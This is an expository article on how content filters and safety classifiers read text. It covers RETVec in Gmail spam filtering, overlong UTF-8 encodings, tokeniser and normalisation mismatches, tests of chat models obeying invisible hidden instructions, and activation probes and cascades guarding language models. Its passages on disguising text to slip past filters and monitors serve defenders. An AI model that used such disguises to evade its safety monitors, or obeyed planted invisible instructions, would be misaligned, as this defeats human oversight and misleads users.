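It first writes each character's code point as a 24-digit binary number. The letter "p" is U+0070, or 112 in decimal, so its code is 000000000000000001110000. The highest Unicode code point needs only 21 digits, so every character fits and no unknown token is needed.

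RETVec reads at most 16 characters of each word and represents each character as 24 zeros and ones, so its full input is 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. "Prize" uses five of the 16 character places. "Characteristically" has 18 letters and loses the last two. Such losses rarely matter, because about 95% of the words in a list covering 157 languages have 15 characters or fewer. Raising the limit to 32 did not improve accuracy.

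Like UTF-8 bytes, RETVec's code for a character does not show what the character looks like. The codes for Latin "e" and "d" differ in one binary digit, while those for Latin "e" and Cyrillic "е" differ in three. RETVec therefore has to learn in training which characters look alike.

A small network with 230,000 parameters turns the 384 digits into a vector of 256 numbers. Its training data started with 88.8 million different words, plus about a tenth as many random strings. Bursztein and colleagues made 20 copies of each and put errors into 16 of them. The errors included missing letters, swapped letters, keyboard slips, added punctuation and homoglyphs, and affected up to a quarter of the characters in a word.

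The training places different versions of a word close together and moves different words apart. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, whose highest value is 1. Leaving out a step that selects the most useful pairs, the loss for one word is

loss = ¼ × ln(1 + exp(−4 × (s − 0.5))) + ¹⁄₄₀ × ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(40 × (tⱼ − 0.5))),

where s is the similarity between two versions of the word, and each tⱼ is its similarity to a different word. If "prize" and "przie" have a similarity of 0.3, the first term is 0.29, and it falls to 0.05 when training has raised the similarity to 0.9. The second term is close to zero as long as other words stay well below 0.5, but a single one at 0.9 adds 0.40.

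This creates a conflict for pairs such as "prize" and "price", where one word is a possible misspelling of the other. Training moves their vectors closer together in some examples and further apart in others. The classifier that receives the vectors can use the rest of the message to decide which word the writer meant.

### Tests with typos and deliberate changes

Bursztein and colleagues trained small classifiers with RETVec and with several other encoders, then added random typos to the test data. The table shows the percentage of news articles that the classifiers assigned to the correct topic out of four, averaged over three types of network.

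| Encoder | No typos | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 50% | Typos in every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 91.8 | 89.9 | 82.8 | 51.5 |
| BPE | 91.6 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 46.3 |
| Whole words | 92.0 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 49.1 |
| RETVec, 24-bit code only | 91.0 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 68.5 |
| RETVec with typo training | 92.6 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 81.2 |

The full version of RETVec did best in every column. But its lead over SentencePiece was less than 2 points when a fifth of the words had typos, and Bursztein and colleagues put the typical typo rate in search queries at 16% to 19%. RETVec is therefore most useful for text with far more errors than people make by accident, which a spam filter may have to handle.

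They also ran three published programs that search for changes to a text's letters that will make a classifier get it wrong. The programs succeeded on 71% of the articles that a small Transformer had classified correctly with SentencePiece, compared with 68% for BPE and 45% for RETVec. RETVec clearly improved worst-case robustness, which few of the experiments on byte-level models measure, but a determined sender would still often succeed.

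### RETVec in Gmail

Bursztein and colleagues also put RETVec into a version of the Transformer that Google uses to filter spam. They compared it with SentencePiece on an internal set of emails, keeping everything else the same. When both versions were set to wrongly flag 0.80% of legitimate messages, RETVec raised the share of spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points.

The paper also gives this gain as 38% of the spam that the old version missed. The two figures imply that the old version missed about 134 out of every 10,000 spam messages (0.51% ÷ 0.38 = 1.34%) and the new one about 83. The gain is useful for a service as large as Gmail, where even a small percentage is many messages.

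In its announcement, Google (2023) says more loosely that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%. If the old filter already caught nearly 99% of spam, the detection rate could not have risen by that much, so the figure only makes sense as the reduction in missed spam.

| Measure | Change that Google reports |
|---|---|
| Spam detection | 38% better |
| Legitimate messages wrongly flagged | 19.4% fewer |
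| Use of TPUs | 83% less |

Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that missed spam fell by nearly 18%, a figure that is not in the text of Google's announcement. This figure does not necessarily contradict the 38%. An operator can use a better classifier to catch much more spam with the same number of false alarms, or to make a smaller gain in spam caught and also reduce false alarms. Google may have reported one figure for each choice.

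The saving in computation is the most surprising result, since reading smaller units usually takes more computation. RETVec avoids this by giving the classifier one vector per word, so the input is shorter than a sequence of subword tokens. It also uses a small network in place of a table of parameters, which had about 8 million entries for a 32,000-piece vocabulary in the paper's tests. Google says this let it use a smaller Transformer with no loss of performance, so the 83% saving reflects both the new encoder and the smaller classifier.

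Dividing the work between the main processor and the TPU brings a further saving. The processor sends the TPU 16 whole numbers for each word, one per character, and the TPU expands them into the 384 binary digits. None of these savings would apply to a model like ByT5, which runs every layer on every byte.

Google reported these figures about its own filter and has not published the test emails. The figures cover all spam together, so they do not show how much of the extra spam contained disguised words.

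### Is it the input units or the training?

Both filters read smaller units than a subword model does, and both learned from text that contained errors or disguises. An operator needs to know which of these two changes matters more, because adding altered examples to an existing classifier's training data is much easier than changing the units it reads.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) studied this question before Jigsaw's launch, in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*. They altered the words most closely associated with toxicity in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, by scrambling letters, inserting homoglyphs or substituting similar words. They also repeated harmless phrases at the end of each comment to dilute the toxic part. Ten people rated a sample of the comments, and the changes made no statistically significant difference to how toxic the raters found them.

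The table gives the recall of three classifiers, which is the share of toxic comments each one caught. ELMo is an older language model that builds its word vectors from characters. CDAE, the team's own model, also reads characters and was trained to restore altered words.

| Model | Input | Clean comments | Altered comments | Altered comments, after training on similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
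| BERT | subwords | 91.4% | 60.4% | 76.5% |
| ELMo | characters | 88.7% | 56.9% | 69.6% |
| CDAE | characters | 89.4% | 59.7% | 73.3% |

ELMo lost slightly more of its recall on altered comments than BERT did, even though ELMo reads characters. Training BERT on altered comments raised its recall by 16 points, but it still caught fewer toxic comments than it had on clean text.

BERT handled the repeated phrases better than CDAE did, which partly hides the effect of the input units. When only the words were altered, CDAE caught 64.2% and BERT 60.8%. After both models had trained on comments altered in this way, the figures were 70.6% and 69.7%. This training therefore helped more than the choice of input, and it narrowed the gap between the models from 3.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

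The training lowered F1 scores on clean comments, from 0.685 to 0.653 for BERT and from 0.677 to 0.651 for CDAE. Kurita and colleagues also point out that the method depends on knowing what changes to expect. They put their training and test comments through the same procedure, but a real sender can choose other words or other changes.

Averaging the scores of BERT and CDAE gave the best results on altered comments. After training on altered text, the pair caught 79.9% of the toxic comments, more than either model alone. An operator who already has a subword classifier could therefore add a character-level one, but would have to run both.

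Bursztein and colleagues also tested RETVec's 24-bit code without the trained network. The code alone did no better than SentencePiece when a fifth of the words had typos, but when every word did, it scored 17 points higher, and the trained network added another 13. The 17-point gain is not due only to reading characters, since RETVec also keeps words whole. An encoder that looked up whole words also beat SentencePiece when half of the words had typos.

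In the deliberate searches, by contrast, the programs succeeded against the small Transformer on 45.6% of articles with the code alone and 44.8% with the trained network, so nearly all the protection came from the code. Against a convolutional classifier, the average success rate was about 52% with BPE, 51% with the code alone and 43% with the trained network, so nearly all the protection came from the training. How much the code and the training each contribute evidently depends on the classifier.

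The benefit of typo training also depends on the model's size. In a larger Transformer pretrained on a large amount of English text, typo training made a significant difference only when more than half of the words had errors. Bursztein and colleagues conclude that the plain code is probably the better choice for such models, because they can learn good word vectors themselves.

Jigsaw's test with 30% of the letters replaced is the fairest comparison of equally trained models, and the byte-level model led by 1.5 points. An operator whose subword classifier performs poorly on disguised text would do well to try training it on altered examples first, and to check that it still works on clean messages. For a new filter, it is worth combining character or byte units with altered training data.

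## Must a filter read text in the same way as the model it protects?

A filter does not have to read text in the same way as the model it protects, but it must recover every meaning that the model could act on. If the model decodes a disguised message and the filter doesn't, the message gets through however well the filter applies its policy. Reading bytes closes only part of this gap. Developers can also narrow it by cleaning the text once for both the filter and the model, by building the filter on the model's internal vectors, or by checking the model's answer together with the question.

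### The slash that web servers missed

Web servers had this problem long before language models did. A server has to keep visitors inside one folder of public files, so it refuses addresses that use "../" to leave that folder. In 2000, Microsoft's IIS server software could miss a character in "../" that was encoded in an unusual way.

The slash is U+002F, and its only valid UTF-8 form is the single byte 2F, or 101111 in binary. But the same number also fits the two-byte layout if somebody pads it with zeros to eleven bits:

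00000101111 → 00000 and 101111 → 11000000 10101111, or C0 AF.

An overlong form in UTF-8 pads a character's code with leading zeros so that it takes up more bytes than it needs. For example, the "p" of "prize" becomes C1 B0 instead of 70. A filter that searches for the bytes 70 72 69 7A 65 won't find C1 B0 72 69 7A 65, but a lenient decoder turns both into "prize".

The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) describes the failure using two processes, A and B. Process A checks the bytes without looking for overlong forms, and process B then decodes them into characters that A should have filtered out. Kuhn (2001), in *Unicode 3.1 and contradictions*, makes the more general point that problems arise when a program makes its security checks on one representation of the text and interprets another.

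Bailiff (2000), in *IIS %c1%1c remote command execution*, quotes Florian Weimer, who blames both the timing of the server's check and a decoder that accepted overlong forms. Fixing either would have removed the vulnerability. According to Microsoft's *Overlong UTF-8 escapes bite*, the Nimda worm exploited this class of bug. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, mentions a widespread attack of this kind on web servers in 2001 and requires decoders to protect against invalid sequences.

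Until November 2000, the Unicode standard prohibited programs from writing overlong forms but allowed reading them. Its text included a note that decoders were simpler if they didn't check for these forms. A corrigendum that month prohibited reading them too, so any two programs that follow the standard now read the same characters from a valid string.

### Where a filter and a language model can differ

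Let r_F(x) be what the filter recovers from a text x, r_M(x) what the model recovers, and B the set of messages that the operator wants to block. The failure is

r_F(x) ∉ B and r_M(x) ∈ B.

If the filter recovers an unwanted message that the model can't read, the result is only a false alarm. A filter can therefore safely read more than the model does.

A filter and the model it protects can read text differently because they use different tokenisers. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the tokenisers of DeBERTa, a small classifier, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety model with 8 billion parameters. Sequences of DeBERTa tokens became 1.73 times as long (± 0.16) under Llama Guard's tokeniser, so 20 tokens became about 35. The test used 100 random token sequences, which rarely form ordinary words, so the ratio is probably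 lower for normal messages. The length difference also doesn't show that either model misunderstands the text. Leong suggests that the mismatch may make text tuned to mislead one classifier less likely to mislead the other, but did not test this.

At that ratio, a filter with a 512-token window could hold only as much text as the other model encodes in about 296 tokens, so it might not fit all of a message that the model reads to the end.

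A filter and a model that share a tokeniser can still receive different tokens, because a vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same text. Altıntaş and colleagues cite evidence that splitting a text in an unusual way can change a safety model's verdict. Senders have much less control over the split when a service accepts only text and runs the tokeniser itself.

A filter and a model can also normalise text differently. *Unicode issues*, a chapter of an online guide for programmers, reports that full-width characters got past security checks in 2007. NFKC turns the full-width slash into an ordinary one, so a check that runs before NFKC misses a slash that a later program will receive. Similarly, XGLM's tokeniser applies NFKC, so the model receives a full-width "prize" as the plain word, while a filter that searches the raw text for listed words finds no match.

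A filter can also remove too much from the text it checks. If it deletes invisible characters from its own copy but the model receives the original, the model may recover information that the filter deleted. This is another reason to check the original as well.

A filter and the model it protects probably differ most in decoding ability, because the filter is usually much smaller and so worse at reading base64 and similar codes.

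Disguise makes the model's task harder too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two kinds of disguise. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They warn that people can probably find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

### Instructions that people cannot see

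In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether chat models act on text that is invisible to people. A normal CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and programs can't. This test reverses the roles because a program receives the invisible characters, while a reader sees only an ordinary question.

The test has 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to answer with a specific wrong word. Graves used two invisible encodings and four prompt conditions, ranging from no hint to full decoding rules, and added a control version with no hidden text. That makes 30 × (2 × 4 + 1) = 270 cases. Five models answered them with and without a tool for running Python code, giving 8,308 answers in all. An answer counted as compliant if it contained only the hidden word.

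| Model | Complied without the tool | Complied with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

These averages overstate the everyday risk because most cases included hints. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and 11% with it. With both hints and the tool, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. Someone who controls only a web page normally can't add hints to a model's instructions, so Graves treats the results with hints as a measure of what models can decode.

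Compliance is only a rough measure of that ability, since a model can decode an instruction without following it. Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often when the hidden text told them to ignore earlier instructions, even though those cases always included the full decoding rules.

The tool results matter most for filter design. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the same model in both columns, so even an exact copy of the protected model would read disguised text less well without tools. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also differed in which encoding they followed more readily, so a filter built on one company's model may miss text that another company's model can read.

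An operator can deal with part of this problem by filtering what the tools return. Once a program has decoded the hidden text, the model receives the result as ordinary characters, which a filter can read. Graves also suggests flagging code that appears to decode invisible text.

### One cleaned text for both

The simplest remedy, which follows from the overlong slash, is to decode and clean the text once, then pass the result to both the filter and the model. Under a similar rule in the corrigendum, a program may use a function that doesn't check for illegal bytes, but only on data that has already passed such a check.

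Graves recommends removing the invisible characters used in such encodings before the text reaches the model, ideally in the tokeniser, but keeping the joiners that some scripts and many emoji need.

Clearer standards could make this easier, as they did with overlong forms. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) propose a rule of this kind for Unicode 18.0 in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. Variation selectors are invisible characters that choose between versions of the character before them, so a long run of them has no normal use. The proposed rule would let software treat such a run as an error without guessing what it was for.

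Giving the filter and the model the same text seems to conflict with the earlier advice to normalise a copy and keep the original. A reasonable compromise is to clean the shared text only in ways that lose almost nothing, such as rejecting invalid UTF-8 and applying NFC. The filter can then apply NFKC and look-alike mapping to its own copy, and check both that copy and the text the model receives.

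None of this helps with base64 or letter ciphers. For those, the filter has to either decode the text or read the encoded text about as well as the model does.

### Building the filter on the model's own vectors

A filter can also use work that the protected model has already done. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a vector, and a small classifier called a probe can take those vectors as its input. In the simplest kind, the probability that the text is unwanted is

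p = σ(w · ψₜ + b), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)),

where ψₜ is the model's vector at token t, and the probe learns w and b from labelled examples.

A probe shares the model's tokeniser and normalisation, and any decoding the model has done by the layer the probe reads. If the model has decoded "cHJpemU=" as "prize", its vectors may carry that meaning, and the probe can learn to detect it. This is a good reason to expect probes to cope with disguised text, although the published figures combine many kinds of attack and do not isolate this effect.

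Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained a probe to detect requests connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using vectors from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. During training they averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it also flagged more harmless science questions.

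Probes need very little computation. In an example from the same paper, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

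Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages over all tokens dilutes the evidence: if only 10 tokens out of 10,000 reveal the request, they make up 0.1% of the average. One of their designs therefore uses the highest-scoring tokens:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the vector at token j after some processing, and each vₕ is a learned vector that can pick out a different kind of evidence. This improved results on long prompts. However, Kramár and colleagues report that none of their techniques did much to stop people who adapt their prompts to the filter.

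### Checking the answer together with the question

If the model decodes a hidden question and answers in plain words, a filter that could not read the question can still read the answer, which often reveals what the model understood.

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the input with one classifier and the output with another. Cunningham and colleagues found that it could miss exchanges whose meaning was clear only when the input and output were read together. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first checks the question and then reads both question and answer as the model generates the answer. They used their existing input classifier for this without special training, since it worked well enough when it received the answer too.

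The next table compares four systems. A "serious failure" is a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
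| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The failure rates are based on very few failures. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the first system and 2 in 226,000 to the second. If the two systems were equally weak, chance would produce a split this favourable to the second about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger if we pool the three newer systems, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were as weak as the first, chance would produce an improvement this large less than 5% of the time. However, the systems protected different models, and the test questions changed.

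No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the last system, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. Experts working outside the main test did find such methods against the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Most of the drop in refusals from the original system to the last one does not come from exchange classifiers or probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the original system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The last system refuses 0.05% of queries, but the 2026 version of separate input and output checks already refused just 0.073%. Part of the drop may come from a change in units, since the older figure counts conversations and the newer ones count queries.

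### Paying for a capable filter

Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every message with a model as capable as the protected one could double the cost of the service. The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%. The usual way to save money is a cascade, in which a cheap first stage checks everything and sends only doubtful messages to an expensive second stage:

cost = c₁ + s × c₂,

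where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of each stage per message and s is the share of messages that reach the second.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per message, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, lowers the total to about 0.055 units. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their fortyfold figure compares the last system with the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than the system before it.

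Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. It relies on the probe when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends inputs with scores in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

In a cascade, the second stage never receives a message that the first stage classifies as harmless. This is a weakness against disguised text, because if the first stage is a small classifier that can't read base64, a second stage that can read it makes no difference. A probe is a better first stage in this respect because it uses the protected model's own ability to read the text.

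However, there is still a benefit in having a second reader that works differently. Anthropic's last system calculates its final score for doubtful exchanges as

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

In the tests on recorded exchanges, combining a probe with a separate classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely in their scores than two separate classifiers did, so one could often catch what the other missed. They chose the best weights for combining the scores using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

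### A byte-level filter in front of a subword model

The bytes of a text determine its tokens, so a byte-level filter at least receives all the information that the model's tokeniser does. A WordPiece filter may replace a whole word with the unknown token because of one unusual character, while a model with byte-level BPE behind it still receives every byte.

This advantage depends on the filter's position. If the service decodes or normalises the text after the filter reads it, the filter and the model receive different strings, as with the overlong slash. The filter should come after those steps or apply them to its own copy of the text.

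Reading bytes does not give a small filter the decoding ability of a large model. It could even widen the gap between them if the operator has to choose a smaller filter to offset the extra compute that longer byte sequences need. The TokSuite results suggest that a large subword model may also understand damaged text that a small byte-level filter gets wrong.

A byte-level filter also has to process the text separately, because reusing a subword model's vectors, as a probe does, would make it depend on the model's tokens. Separate processing takes more compute, but the filter's errors may also differ more from the probe's, and Anthropic's results suggest that such differences are useful. A byte-level filter may therefore be most promising as a second filter alongside a probe.

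A byte-level filter probably narrows the gap between what the filter and the model can read when words are misspelt or lightly altered, but probably does little when text is encoded. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. A proper test would have to count the messages that the model can read and the filter wrongly passes, because the filter's accuracy alone doesn't measure how much the model can read.
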